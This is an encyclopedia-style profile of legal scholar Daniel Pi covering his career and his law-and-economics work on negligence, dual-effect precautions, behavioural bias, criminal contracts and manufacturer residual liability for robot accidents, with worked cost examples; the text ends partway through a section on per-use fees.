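# Daniel Pi: legal career and work on liability for robots

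## Who is Daniel Pi, and where did he train and teach?

Daniel Pi is an American legal scholar who works in law and economics, the study of the incentives and costs that legal rules create. He co-wrote two papers on who should pay when a robot injures someone. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, described the legal problems that arise when a machine acts only partly under a person's control. In a companion paper, Guerra and colleagues used an economic model to propose a rule that combines liability for carelessness with manufacturer liability that applies even if the manufacturer was careful. Alice Guerra is an economist at the University of Bologna, and Francesco Parisi had posts at Bologna and the University of Minnesota's law school when the papers came out.

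Pi signed the first paper from the University of Maine School of Law, where he held a visiting post that he has since left. He joined the law school of the University of New Hampshire (UNH) in autumn 2023.

### Training

Pi majored in film and television production at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, then earned a J.D., the standard American law degree, at the University of Minnesota, with a concentration in criminal law. He graduated from law school magna cum laude, according to *Lawsuits, Courts, and Executive Authority*, a page from UNH's Carsey School of Public Policy that has the fullest biography of him. None of his employers' biographies gives a year for either degree.

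Pi did his doctorate in Europe, studying at Bologna and Hamburg as a fellow of Erasmus Mundus, a European Union scheme that funds study across several universities. The degree was probably the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, which *Essays on Precedent and Statute* (Yalnazov, 2018) describes as a joint programme of Bologna, Hamburg and Rotterdam. Pi won the Göran Skogh Award of the European Association of Law and Economics in 2014, the first firm date in his career.

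Pi's thesis, *Essays in Law & Economics* (Pi, 2019), came five years later and collected three articles, none of them about robots. The first deals with paradoxes in theories of bounded rationality, which describe how people decide when they have limited time, information and power to calculate. The second applies the same "meta-rational" approach to criminal law. The third is separate from the other two and gives economic arguments against regulating speech. Pi had already written about robots outside the thesis. *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2015), a draft posted online in April 2015, applied the economic model of accidents to automated machines.

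### Posts and teaching

Before joining UNH Franklin Pierce School of Law, Pi was a visiting assistant professor at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School in Virginia, then at Mitchell Hamline School of Law in Minnesota, and then at Maine's law school, according to the school's announcement, *UNH Franklin Pierce Welcomes Two New Professors*.

The dates of these posts are harder to establish. The University of Maine School of Law announced Pi's arrival on an undated page, but he probably started in autumn 2019, 2020 or 2021. Maine credited him with a finished doctorate, and his Bologna thesis dates from January 2019. Maine also gave him a course for the fall, so autumn 2019 is the earliest likely start. The latest likely start is autumn 2021, because the first robot paper appeared online with his Maine affiliation on 25 November 2021.

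The only clue to when Pi taught at George Mason and Mitchell Hamline comes from the Carsey School, which reports that the class of 2019 elected him faculty speaker at its graduation but doesn't name the law school. If he came to Maine no earlier than autumn 2019, the law school must have been George Mason or Mitchell Hamline, and he was presumably teaching there by the 2018–19 academic year.

Maine hired him to teach criminal procedure in the fall and criminal law in the spring. Across the three schools he also taught contracts, law and economics, philosophy of law and feminist jurisprudence. There is no evidence that he has taught torts, the branch of law that covers accidents, although the University of New Hampshire said in advance only that he would teach "a variety of classes", in person and online. Torts is one of his research subjects. The Carsey School lists it first among the fields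 to which he applies economics, and the University of New Hampshire's *Torts* directory page gives it as his research area.

When UNH Franklin Pierce School of Law hired Pi, it highlighted two recent publications, one on behavioural economics in tort law and one on courts as auditors of legislation, rather than his work on robots. It described his current research as the enforcement of criminal contracts and the foundations of law and economics. His public work there has mostly concerned the constitution. As an assistant professor, he told a local television station that he expected the US Supreme Court to move quickly on Colorado's decision to bar Donald Trump from the ballot, as the school's *WMUR Interview* records. In December 2024 he discussed the pardon of Hunter Biden on television.

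The latest dated evidence of Pi at New Hampshire is a talk on the courts and executive power on 12 March 2025, which the university advertised in the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Carsey Policy Hour* (2025). Whether he still held the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The University of New Hampshire's undated *Faculty Listing* omits him, but this is weak evidence that he has left, because the list may be incomplete. It also omits Mailyn Fidler, whom the school hired at the same time.

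### The economics of accidents

A tort is a civil wrong, such as causing an accident, for which the injured person can claim compensation. In a tort case, a court decides who pays for harm already done. Economists are more interested in how liability affects future accidents, since drivers who know in advance when they will have to pay may drive differently.

Precautions also take time, money or effort, and preventing every car accident would mean banning driving. Economists therefore look for the level of precaution that minimises the total cost of accidents and precautions. In their models, that level is "due care", the care the law requires.

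Suppose a driver regularly passes a pedestrian crossing and, for now, that pedestrians can do nothing to protect themselves. In this invented example, an accident causes $10,000 of harm. If the driver goes fast, the chance of an accident on each trip is 10 in 10,000. Driving carefully cuts the chance to 4 in 10,000 but costs the driver $3 in lost time. Driving very slowly cuts it to 2 in 10,000 but costs $6. The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm, which equals the average cost of accidents per trip over many trips.

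| How the driver drives | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost | Driver's cost under negligence | Driver's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Carefully | $3 | $4 | $7 | $3 | $7 |
| At a crawl | $6 | $2 | $8 | $6 | $8 |

Careful driving has the lowest total, so it is due care. If *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm, then due care, *x\**, is the value of *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

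The American judge Learned Hand put much the same idea into a test for courts in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under Hand's test, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Slowing from fast to careful costs the driver $3 and prevents $6 of expected harm, so a driver who doesn't slow down is negligent. Slowing further to a crawl would cost another $3 and prevent only $2 more, so the test does not require it.

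The last two columns of the table show what the driver pays under two rules. Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less than due care, so a fast driver pays an average of $10 a trip for accidents, while a careful driver loses only the $3 of time. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm pays however careful they were, so the driver bears the total in either case. Careful driving is the cheapest choice under both rules, so a country could adopt either one if its only aim were to make the driver careful.

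Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for accidents that happen even though everyone took due care. These accidents still cost $4 a trip on average, and economists call the burden of paying for them residual liability. The injured pedestrian bears this loss under negligence, because the driver did nothing wrong, while the driver bears it under strict liability.

This affects how much the driver drives. Economists call how much someone does a risky thing the activity level, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Suppose the driver's first trip of the week is worth $20 to them, the second $12, the third $9, the fourth $6, the fifth $4 and the sixth $2. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver pays $3 a trip, so they make the first five trips. But each trip costs $7 in total, because it also exposes pedestrians to $4 of expected harm, and only the first three trips are worth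 that much. The fourth and fifth trips together are worth $10 to the driver but cost the driver and pedestrians a combined $14.

A negligence rule makes the driver careful but does not make them drive less. The American economist Steven Shavell set out this result in 1980, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Let *z* be the number of trips and *u(z)* their total value to the driver. The driver should stop when the value of one more trip, *u′(z)*, has fallen to *x\* + p(x\*)h*, the full cost of a careful trip. Under negligence, the driver continues until it has fallen to *x\**. The difference, *p(x\*)h*, is the expected harm that other people bear.

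Courts could in theory close the gap by treating too much driving as negligence. They would have to find out how often the driver went out and what each journey was worth to them, then decide which journeys were not worth the risk. That is much harder than deciding whether a driver was going too fast at the moment of an accident, which is the kind of question courts normally decide in negligence cases.

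Strict liability is a simpler way to handle the driver's side of the problem. A driver who pays for all harm bears a cost of $7 a trip and stops after three. But pedestrians can usually protect themselves too, and if the driver compensates them in full for every injury, they have no financial reason to look before crossing. A defence of contributory negligence can restore that reason by denying compensation to careless pedestrians. Even then, a pedestrian who looks both ways has no financial reason to cross the dangerous road less often, because the driver will pay for any injury.

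Whoever bears residual liability has a reason to moderate their activity, but the other side does not. Splitting the loss gives each side only part of that reason. Shavell therefore concludes that no rule that depends on care alone can lead both drivers and victims to choose the right levels of care and activity. The choice between negligence and strict liability then depends partly on whose activity it is more important to restrain. There is a case for strict liability if most of the danger comes from how much people drive, and for negligence if most of it comes from how often people walk in front of cars.

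The reasoning depends on some strong assumptions. Courts have to set due care at the right level and judge correctly whether the driver met it. The driver has to have enough money or insurance to pay, but insurance can weaken the incentive if premiums don't vary with how much or how badly someone drives. Full compensation is also an idealisation where injuries are serious, and pedestrians have good non-financial reasons to avoid being hit. The reasoning also assumes that drivers weigh costs and risks accurately, while the first chapter of Pi's thesis covers bounded rationality, which is about people who cannot do that.

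In their 2015 draft, Guerra and Pi used the same basic model, in which only the party causing the harm can prevent it, but they made that party an automated technology instead of a driver. They studied what they called the "adoption phase", when some people have the technology and others do not. They found that a negligence standard tailored to the technology would produce the right level of care during this phase, but that there was no way to improve on the standard model with respect to activity levels.

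## What has his research shown about accidents between people?

In the example above, the driver may cause an accident and the pedestrian may suffer it. When two drivers meet at a junction, either could injure the other, and neither knows in advance which it will be. In *Double-Edged Torts*, Luppi, Parisi and Pi (2016) studied how this uncertainty affects the incentives that liability creates. They concluded that the ordinary negligence rule leads people to take too few of the precautions that protect both sides.

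### Precautions that protect both sides

Hunters are one of their main examples. A hunter who keeps a rifle pointed at the ground protects other hunters but gains no protection from them. Bright clothing protects only the wearer, by helping other hunters avoid them. Shooting from a tree stand protects everyone, because the hunter has a better view, fires downwards and sits above other hunters' line of fire. On the road, driving sober protects other people, a seatbelt protects the person wearing it, and headlights help drivers see and be seen.

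The 2013 draft calls measures like tree stands and headlights "hybrid precautions", and the published article calls them "dual-effect precautions". Luppi and colleagues think that most precautions have some dual effect, and that most accidents involve some uncertainty about roles. They include product liability and trespass among the exceptions. The two people can be doing different things. For example, a skateboarder might damage a landowner's property, or might fall because the landowner has neglected it.

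Suppose using a tree stand for a day costs a hunter $10, and it cuts the expected harm to other hunters by $6 and to the hunter by $6. The stand is worth using because it prevents $12 of expected harm for $10.

If a hunter on the ground shoots someone, however, the court looks back at that accident and considers how far a stand would have protected other people. Because that protection is worth $6 and a stand costs $10, the court finds that the hunter did not need one. Hunters who think only of their own safety make the same comparison and also stay on the ground. The table shows how the hunter fares under four rules, assuming that other hunters take due care and that anyone entitled to compensation receives it in full.

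| Rule | What the hunter saves by using a stand | Cost of the stand | Does a self-interested hunter use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $6 of their own injuries | $10 | No |
| Strict liability | $6 of compensation to others | $10 | No |
| Negligence, counting only harm to others | $6 of their own injuries | $10 | No |
| Negligence, counting harm to both | At least $12 | $10 | Yes |

The first two rows show one of the draft's more surprising results, that strict liability and no liability create the same incentive to take dual-effect precautions when the two risks are equal. Strict liability gives hunters a reason to be careful by making them pay for the injuries they cause, but it removes another reason by entitling them to compensation for the injuries they suffer.

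The last row shows the change that Luppi and colleagues propose. Courts would still use negligence, but they would count the whole reduction in accidents when setting due care, so due care would include the stand. A hunter without one would bear $6 more in injuries of their own and would also have to compensate anyone they shot, at an average cost of at least another $6.

Let *d* be the cost of a dual-effect precaution, *p₁(d)* the chance that the hunter injures someone, *p₂(d)* the chance that someone injures the hunter, and *h* the harm in either case. Courts now look for the *d* that minimises *d + p₁(d)h*. Luppi and colleagues want them to minimise *d + p₁(d)h + p₂(d)h*, which sets a higher standard whenever the precaution also protects the person taking it.

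A defence of contributory negligence does not generally solve the problem. When the hunter without a stand is the victim, the court considers whether the stand would have been worth its cost as protection for the victim, and again compares a $6 benefit with a $10 cost. The court may consider each half of the benefit in a separate case, but it never adds the two together.

The draft considered single-effect precautions separately and found that the existing standard for injurers already set them at the right level. In the published article, however, Luppi and colleagues found that ordinary negligence leads people to take too many single-effect precautions and too few dual-effect ones. The excess presumably arises because people who do without a tree stand have more need of bright clothing and careful rifle handling.

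Shavell's result that only the side bearing residual liability has a reason to do less of the activity also changes when people don't know whether they will be the injurer or the victim. Suppose even a careful day's hunting creates $4 of expected harm to others and $4 to the hunter. Hunters bear their own $4 under negligence and pay $4 to others under strict liability, so the choice of rule doesn't affect how often they hunt. Each hunter has some reason to hunt less, but bears only half of the $8 and still hunts too much. The two rules have exactly the same effect only when the risks are equal. A lorry driver and a cyclist can each injure the other, but the cyclist is far more likely to be the victim, so the choice of rule still matters.

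### Counting both risks in court

The proposal departs from how courts usually reason. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, described an "alignment principle" in negligence law, under which courts setting the standard of care consider the same risks for which they impose liability. Under the proposal, courts would also consider the danger to the hunter when setting the standard, although the hunter would be liable only for harm to someone else.

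A lawyer might object that this breaks the link between fault and injury. The risk of the hunter being shot did not cause the victim's wound, so it is hard to see why that risk should count against the hunter. Luppi and colleagues answer that how much care people owe and which injuries they must pay for are separate questions. A stand would also have made this shooting less likely, so the injury is still one of the risks that made it careless to hunt without one. This answer would not work for bright clothing, because a hunter in dull colours is no more likely to shoot anyone, and the proposal would not make that hunter liable.

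American legal doctrine has already moved some way towards the proposal. Judges often rely on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of American law. The 1965 Restatement of tort law described the duty of care only in terms of harm to others. The 2010 version dropped that limit, and under its commentary, courts should consider all the foreseeable risks when someone's conduct endangers both themselves and others. The commentary specifically mentions highway traffic. A court that followed it could probably count a driver's own safety when deciding whether they should have had their headlights on, so the proposal departs less from the 2010 text than from the practice that Luppi and colleagues criticise. They acknowledge that the text is close to their proposal, but say it addresses harm to oneself in general and would need some interpretation to cover a second, separate accident.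 They knew of no judicial opinion that recognised dual-effect precautions as a category.

In practice, the necessary evidence would be hard to obtain. A judge who knows how one hunter shot another would also have to estimate how likely the shooter was to be shot by someone else, in an accident that never happened. Luppi and colleagues concede that courts may be bad at this and suggest two alternatives. Regulators could require particular precautions, although regulations are poorly suited to unusual cases and hard to enforce fully. Or courts could keep the present standard and place residual liability on whichever side has more, or more effective, dual-effect precautions available.

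### Should the law correct for bias?

*Double-Edged Torts* assumes that people judge risks accurately. Pi dropped that assumption in a solo article, *The Limits of Behavioral Economics in Tort Law*, published in November 2021 in *The Impact of Behavioral Economics on the Law*, a special issue of the *Review of Law & Economics* that Parisi and Guerra guest-edited. Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart from those of a perfectly rational decision-maker. According to Zamir and Teichman (2024), in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, economists of law at first saw its findings as a threat but have since largely absorbed them. Pi argued that tort law should use the findings only in narrow circumstances.

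The circumstances concern punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Pi found that they can lead irrational injurers to take the right amount of care if three conditions hold:

- the injurers' bias is systematic;
- the law can state due care as a quantity;
- victims cannot take meaningful precautions of their own.

The driver at the pedestrian crossing shows how this could work. Under negligence, a fast trip costs that driver $10 on average and a careful one $3. If the driver believes that accidents are only a fifth as likely as they are, a fast trip seems to cost $2, so the driver speeds. If the court doubles the damages, a fast trip seems to cost $4 and the driver slows down.

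The correction works only if the court knows which way drivers err and roughly by how much. If some drivers are overconfident and others are timid, no single increase suits them all. Under a numerical standard, such as a speed limit, drivers know exactly how to avoid liability. But if the law requires only that they drive reasonably, doubled damages may frighten some of them into driving so slowly that it does more harm than good.

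The third condition matters because punitive damages correct only the injurer. They do not correct a pedestrian who underestimates the danger, and a pedestrian who could collect twice the loss has less financial reason to look before crossing. The example works only because it assumes that pedestrians can do nothing to protect themselves. Most real crossings would not meet this condition, nor would the hunting and driving accidents in *Double-Edged Torts*, where both sides can take precautions.

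Pi concludes that in all other cases the law should presume that people are rational, whether or not they are. This claim is about what liability rules can usefully do, so someone could accept it and still believe that bias is common. It is more cautious than some of his earlier work. In *Biasing, Debiasing, and the Law* (2014), Pi, Parisi and Luppi explored how the law might exploit people's biases to improve outcomes when their incentives were otherwise poor. They called two such strategies "benevolent biasing" and "cognitive leveraging".

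Behavioural scholars can reply that punitive damages are only one tool. Pi's co-author Luppi made a version of this argument in the same special issue. In *Behavioral Biases and the Law* (2021), she compared two strategies in tort, consumer safety and property law. The first, "debiasing through law", is an idea she takes from Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein, and it tries to reduce the error itself. Requiring a manufacturer to tell buyers how often its ladders cause falls would be an example. The second is to "insulate" outcomes from the bias without changing how people think. Neither strategy requires a court to work out how much to increase damages.

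A second reply is more difficult for Pi because it concerns liability itself. In the same issue, Miceli and Segerson's *The Role of Bias in Economic Models of Law* (2021) used a standard accident model to examine consumers who misjudge risky products, and discussed how their bias can affect who should be liable. Suppose buyers think a ladder is safer than it is. If they bear the cost of falls, they buy too many ladders. If the manufacturer has to pay, it adds the expected cost to the price, so buyers take the danger into account without having to estimate it. Bias would then be a reason to change the liability rule, even where Pi's three conditions do not hold.

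The reply is strong but not decisive. Buyers who expect full compensation may, like the pedestrians, take less care when they use their ladders. Whether manufacturer liability helps therefore depends on whether misjudged purchases or careless use causes more loss. Pi's general presumption of rationality is hard to defend where misjudged purchases clearly cause more, but easier to defend where courts cannot tell which does.

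### Contracts between criminals

Pi has also applied the economics of incentives to contracts. When UNH Franklin Pierce School of Law hired him, it mentioned a project on criminal contracts, which matches Pi (2022), *Honor Among Thieves*, a paper dated 3 November 2022. No journal appears to have published the paper.

Courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to commit a crime. If a shopkeeper hires an arsonist to burn down a rival's shop, neither can sue the other, so the deal depends on trust. Pi proposes to let the person who promised the crime sue, but not the person who received the promise. The arsonist could sue for the fee, but the shopkeeper would have no remedy if the arsonist took the money and did nothing. Pi argues that fewer people would then be willing to hire someone to commit a crime and that, because a contract needs both sides to agree, there would be fewer criminal deals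 than if courts enforced nothing.

The rule could also have the opposite effect in some cases. Some arsonists presumably turn work down because they fear the client will not pay, and a right to sue for the fee would reassure them. Much would depend on whether they had to commit the crime before they could sue. An arsonist who sued after committing the crime would also have to describe it to a court, so the right may be of little use.

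### The link to robots

Guerra and colleagues cite *Double-Edged Torts* in their 2021 economic model, part of Pi's work on robots, when they consider accidents in which both sides use robots. The operators are in much the same position as the hunters, since either robot could injure the other side.

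## How did he, Alice Guerra and Francesco Parisi come to write about robots?

Guerra and Pi started working on robots as doctoral students, and Parisi joined them as an author several years later. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Guerra (2015) thanked Pi for discussions about automated technology and liability that had led to a joint paper.

Parisi and the Bologna economist Emanuela Carbonara introduced Guerra to law and economics when she was a master's student. She then joined the European Doctorate in Law and Economics and defended her thesis in Rotterdam in December 2015. Her thesis lists Pi's affiliations as Bologna's economics department and Hamburg's Institute of Law and Economics, which is further evidence that he was in the programme too.

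Parisi studied law in Rome and Berkeley, then earned a doctorate in economics at George Mason University. Since 2006 he has been a professor at both Minnesota and Bologna, where Pi also studied. The title page of Guerra's thesis lists him as one of her supervisors. His role in Pi's training is less clear. In a 2026 CV, Parisi includes Guerra and Pi among the students he advised or whose dissertation committees he sat on, but he does not say which he did for whom.

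### The 2015 draft

Guerra and Pi presented their work at two conferences and a doctoral seminar in 2014, and posted a draft of *Tort Law for Robots* in April 2015. Guerra based the third chapter of her thesis largely on that draft.

The chapter divides the spread of an automated technology into three phases. In the experimental phase, consumers cannot yet buy it. In the adoption phase, it is at least as safe as a human and people choose whether to switch. In the refinement phase, nearly everyone has switched. Most of the analysis concerns the adoption phase, when the law has two conflicting aims. Less liability makes the technology cheaper, so more people buy it, but it also gives manufacturers less reason to make it safer.

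Guerra and Pi simplified the problem by treating the manufacturer and the user as a single injurer. If the manufacturer is liable for accidents, it raises the price to cover them. If the user is liable, the user will pay less for the machine. Either way, they share the cost through the market, much as buyers and sellers share a sales tax. This simplification works only if the market is competitive and both sides know the risks. Guerra acknowledged that it matters who is liable if manufacturers know more than buyers, which seems likely for a new and complicated machine.

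In the model, the injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, and an amount to spend on automation, *a*, which together give an effective level of care:

*f = β(a)x + γa*

Here *β(a)* is how much difference human care makes, and *γ* is the quality of the automation. Courts should set due care at the value of *x* that minimises *x + a + p(f)h*, where *p(f)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. Automation makes accidents less likely and human care less useful, so the law should require less care when a machine is more automated. Guerra and Pi called this a "tailored" negligence standard.

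The example of the driver at the pedestrian crossing can show why tailoring matters. In an ordinary car, driving carefully costs the driver $3 a trip and leaves $4 of expected harm. Suppose an automatic braking system costs $2 a trip. With the system, expected harm is $2 if the driver goes fast. Slowing down still costs $3 and lowers the expected harm to $1.

| What the driver does | Total cost, including harm to pedestrians | Driver's cost if everyone must slow down | Driver's cost if the standard is tailored |
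|---|---|---|---|
| Drives an ordinary car carefully | $7 | $3 | $3 |
| Uses automatic braking and drives fast | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| Uses automatic braking and drives carefully | $6 | $5 | $5 |

Total cost is lowest when the driver relies on automatic braking instead of slowing down. But if courts expect every driver to slow down, a driver who relies on the system is negligent and has to pay for accidents. The ordinary car is then cheaper for the driver, so the driver doesn't buy the system. Under a tailored standard, relying on the system is not negligent, so the driver buys it.

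Tailoring does less to improve activity levels. Guerra and Pi concluded that the law could not improve them during the adoption phase, even if courts used data recorded by automated machines to treat excessive use as negligence. A limit on automated driving would work like a tax on it, and some people would go back to driving themselves. Guerra thought that courts could consider usage once a technology was widespread or compulsory. Even then, a log would record how far a car had travelled but not whether the journeys were worth the risk.

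The tailored standard also leaves pedestrians to bear the remaining $2 of harm. Suppose a better braking system would cut that harm to 50 cents but cost an extra $1 a trip. The system would be worth having, but drivers who are not liable for these accidents have no financial reason to pay for it, and manufacturers have little reason to develop it. The problem is greatest for a fully automated machine, because due care then falls to zero and, as Guerra recognised, a negligence rule becomes a rule of no liability.

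In the first of their 2021 papers, Guerra and colleagues mentioned an early draft by Guerra and Pi called "Tort Law for Robot Actors". This was probably the 2015 draft or another version of it, because the authors are the same and the titles are almost identical. The 2021 paper also reuses an example from the thesis chapter about a slippery stretch of road and a street that teenagers use for drag racing.

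### Accidents that are nobody's fault

Guerra was also working with Carbonara and Parisi on residual liability, the loss from accidents that happen despite due care. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) is about when the two sides should divide this loss. They thanked Pi for his comments on the paper.

Negligence and strict liability each put the whole loss on one side. Economists long resisted splitting it between the two sides because they thought people who paid only part of the loss would take less care. Parisi and others had already shown that the two sides could share the loss without taking less care, if they shared it only when both had been careful.

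At the crossing, for example, the driver and pedestrian could each bear half of the $4 of harm that remains when the driver is careful. A careful trip would then cost the driver $5, while a fast one would still cost $10 because a negligent driver pays for all the harm. The driver would therefore stay careful, and would make four trips a week instead of the five under ordinary negligence. That is still one more than the ideal number, and pedestrians would have less reason to avoid the crossing because they would bear only half the loss.

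Carbonara and colleagues started from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to decide when this compromise is worthwhile. Under this idea, the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. They broke the idea down into six considerations, including whose activity is riskier, whose is more valuable and who can better bear a loss. If driving is both more dangerous and less valuable than walking, drivers should bear more of the loss. If driving is more dangerous but also more valuable, the considerations conflict and sharing the loss may be better. Sharing can also insure both sides when they want to avoid a large loss.

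These results concern an injurer and a victim, with no separate manufacturer. But Guerra included a version of the work in her thesis, immediately before the chapter on robots, and suggested that how the law allocates residual liability could encourage people to develop and adopt safer technology. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) later combined the two subjects with a rule that makes the manufacturer pay when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent.

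### Why robots might need their own rule

The first 2021 paper, *Liability for robots I*, provides the basis for that proposal. Guerra and colleagues argued that a robot differs from an ordinary tool because it takes over some of its operator's decisions. It may also change how it works as it gathers information, so even its designers may be unable to explain or predict what it does. Operators who cannot understand its decisions will often be unwise to override them.

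This leads to accidents that existing law handles badly. A self-driving car might crash because nothing in its software indicated that a stretch of road was unusually slippery. Guerra and colleagues call this a design limitation, meaning a failure in a situation the robot's makers did not foresee. It differs from a malfunction, such as a bug that makes the car misread an ordinary road. Product liability law covers malfunctions, but they argued that it would not normally treat a failure to anticipate every unusual road as a defect. If the operator was careful too, the victim has nobody to claim against.

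Guerra and colleagues wanted to give manufacturers a reason to reduce these failures, for instance by building cars that learn about dangerous roads and share what they learn. As this happens, some failures once considered limitations will count as defects, because a manufacturer can hardly call a danger unforeseen after several crashes on the same bend.

They then surveyed how the law dealt with robots already in use. Aircraft autopilots have the longest history, starting with a 1909 device that kept the wings level. When an autopilot causes an accident in the United States, the airline is generally liable, not the manufacturer. Early manufacturers protected themselves with disclaimers and warnings, and fought claims instead of settling them. Today's manufacturers benefit from detailed safety regulation, because an autopilot that meets the requirements is unlikely to pose a danger that its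 maker could reasonably have foreseen. Pilots also have a duty to watch the system and take over if it becomes unsafe.

Autopilots are an imperfect model for other robots. An airline can pay a trained pilot to supervise the machine, but the owner of a self-driving car may have bought it so as not to concentrate on driving. Holding people responsible because they could have intervened is also hard to reconcile with the argument that intervening will often be unwise.

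Guerra and colleagues found arguments for holding either the manufacturer or the driver of a self-driving car liable. The software is part of the car, so product liability could apply, and courts have already held carmakers responsible for vehicles that accelerated by themselves. But automation is a matter of degree. Cruise control and anti-lock brakes took some control away from drivers without excusing them from liability, and someone who can switch the self-driving system off still has some control. If there is no sharp break between cruise control and a self-driving car, a special rule for robots would require courts to decide which machines it covers.

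American states had done little to settle the question. Tennessee, for example, left liability for accidents involving automated vehicles to existing law, but it was unclear what existing law required.

Surgical robots had produced more lawsuits, but most involved mistakes by the operator, so they didn't offer much more guidance on who should pay when a robot makes the decision itself. Surgeons directly control the arms of systems such as da Vinci, so patients often sue for medical malpractice. They may also sue the manufacturer, and in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) a court held that makers of such devices must warn hospitals about their risks.

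The survey describes the law in autumn 2021 and is not a reliable guide to current law. Britain was then still developing its policy on driverless vehicles, and Japan was debating whether to legalise cars that need no human help in most circumstances. European Union countries had agreed rules for cars that took over some driving tasks but had no specific rules for fully automated ones.

### Could a robot pay for itself?

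Some scholars have proposed making robots legal persons, as companies are. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a special status of "electronic personhood" for autonomous robots. Supporters argue that a registered robot with its own capital or insurance would give victims an obvious party to sue, even if nobody could tell whether the operator or manufacturer was responsible.

Guerra and colleagues pointed out that the threat of paying damages does not deter a robot, because it has no interest in keeping its money. They still thought the idea of making robots pay damages deserved more research, particularly for robots that change so much after sale that it is hard to hold the original manufacturer responsible. Owners might have to post a bond, or part of a robot's earnings could go into a fund for victims. The manufacturer or operator might pay any claims the fund could not cover. None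 of this would necessarily require giving robots legal personhood.

A more ambitious version would treat each robot like a company with investors. Safer robots would lose less money to claims and earn higher profits, so they would attract more investment and drive dangerous ones out of the market. The risk of losing money would influence the investors, even though it would not influence the robot. But if investors could lose only what they had put in, they might give a dangerous robot as little capital as the law allowed. The result would therefore depend largely on how much capital the law required and who paid any claims above that amount.

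### Shared credit and later work

How the three authors divided the work on the 2021 papers is unknown. Both papers list them alphabetically, as do the 2015 draft and the 2016 article with their authors, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. Guerra was the corresponding author of both 2021 papers. Her thesis shows that the robot project grew out of her discussions with Pi, and that Parisi had commented on their early work. Parisi had also written about residual liability with several other co-authors, including Pi in *Double-Edged Torts*.

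Both papers made the shortlist for the 2023 Elinor Ostrom Prize, according to Parisi. The three then wrote *Robotic Torts* (2024) with Levi Seidel, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction. It combined the legal discussion and the economic model from 2021 and kept the same liability rule.

Parisi's 2026 CV lists no further work with Pi on robots or AI. Their most recent joint piece is an encyclopedia entry on utilitarianism and wealth maximisation. It is unconfirmed whether Pi has written about AI without Parisi since 2024.

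## What liability rule did the three propose, and does the argument hold?

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra and colleagues proposed a rule they call manufacturer residual liability (MRL). Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence. The manufacturer pays when neither was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. The operator uses the robot and has some control over it, and the victim is a third party harmed by the robot's decision.

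| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Careful victim | The manufacturer pays | The operator pays |
| Careless victim | The victim bears the loss | Depends on the version of the rule |

If both were careless, the operator pays under simple negligence, the victim bears the loss under contributory negligence, and the court divides the loss according to fault under comparative negligence. The choice among these rules does not affect incentives in the model, because each side does best by being careful if it expects the other to be careful.

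An operator might be negligent by using a medical robot on the wrong patient, skipping maintenance or ignoring the robot's alerts. If the operator was careful but the robot mistook healthy tissue for a tumour and removed it, the manufacturer would pay. MRL doesn't cover accidents that merely involve a robot. If a self-driving car's brakes fail, ordinary product liability applies, because it makes no difference who or what was driving.

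### How much the manufacturer spends on safety

Guerra and colleagues write the total cost of accidents and precautions as:

*(wz/r)p(x,y)L + wx + zy + r*

The first term is the expected harm, and the others are what the operator, the victim and the manufacturer spend. The values in the table are for an invented example that leaves out the victim's care.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
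|---|---|---|
| *x* | Operator's care per use | $5 |
| *w* | Number of times the operator uses the robot | 100 |
| *y* | Victim's care | Left out |
| *z* | Victim's activity, or exposure to the robot | 1 |
| *r* | Manufacturer's spending, including safety research | To be found |
| *p(x,y)* | Effect of care on the risk, before dividing by *r* | 1/(5 + *x*), or 1/10 |
| *L* | Loss from an accident | $100,000 |

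Dividing by *r* means that doubling the manufacturer's spending halves the risk. As in the 2015 draft, it also makes human care less useful.

Under manufacturer residual liability (MRL), the manufacturer pays for all the harm that still occurs when the operator and victim are careful. The manufacturer therefore compares its spending on safety with the claims it expects to pay.

| Safety spending | Expected claims | Manufacturer's total cost |
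|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

The best amount to spend on research is $1,000. An extra dollar of spending reduces expected claims by *wzpL/r²*, so the manufacturer should keep spending until that saving falls to $1. At $500, another dollar would save about $4 in claims, while at $2,000 it would save only 25 cents. This is also the best choice for society, because the manufacturer pays for both the research and the harm it could prevent.

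The operator still has a reason to be careful. Due care costs $5 a use, or $500 for 100 uses. An operator who took no care would save that $500 but would have to pay an expected $2,000 for accidents.

Guerra and colleagues prefer MRL to holding manufacturers liable only for negligent design, because courts would struggle to decide how much research a manufacturer should have done. Manufacturers know more than courts about what safety improvements cost and achieve. This is the strongest argument for MRL, particularly for design limitations, which a court may not recognise as defects.

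### Charging operators for use

The weakness is that careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they use their robots too much. In the example, each use costs the operator $5 in care and creates $10 of expected harm. If the last of *w* uses is worth 55 − 0.4*w* dollars, the operator stops at 125 uses, when the last use is worth the $5 spent on care. The ideal number is 100, when the last use is worth the full $15 of care and expected harm. The extra 25 uses are worth $250 in total but cost $375 if safety spending stays at $1,000.

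The manufacturer can correct this by charging a fee for each use, equal to the expected claims it creates:

*(z/r)pL* = $10

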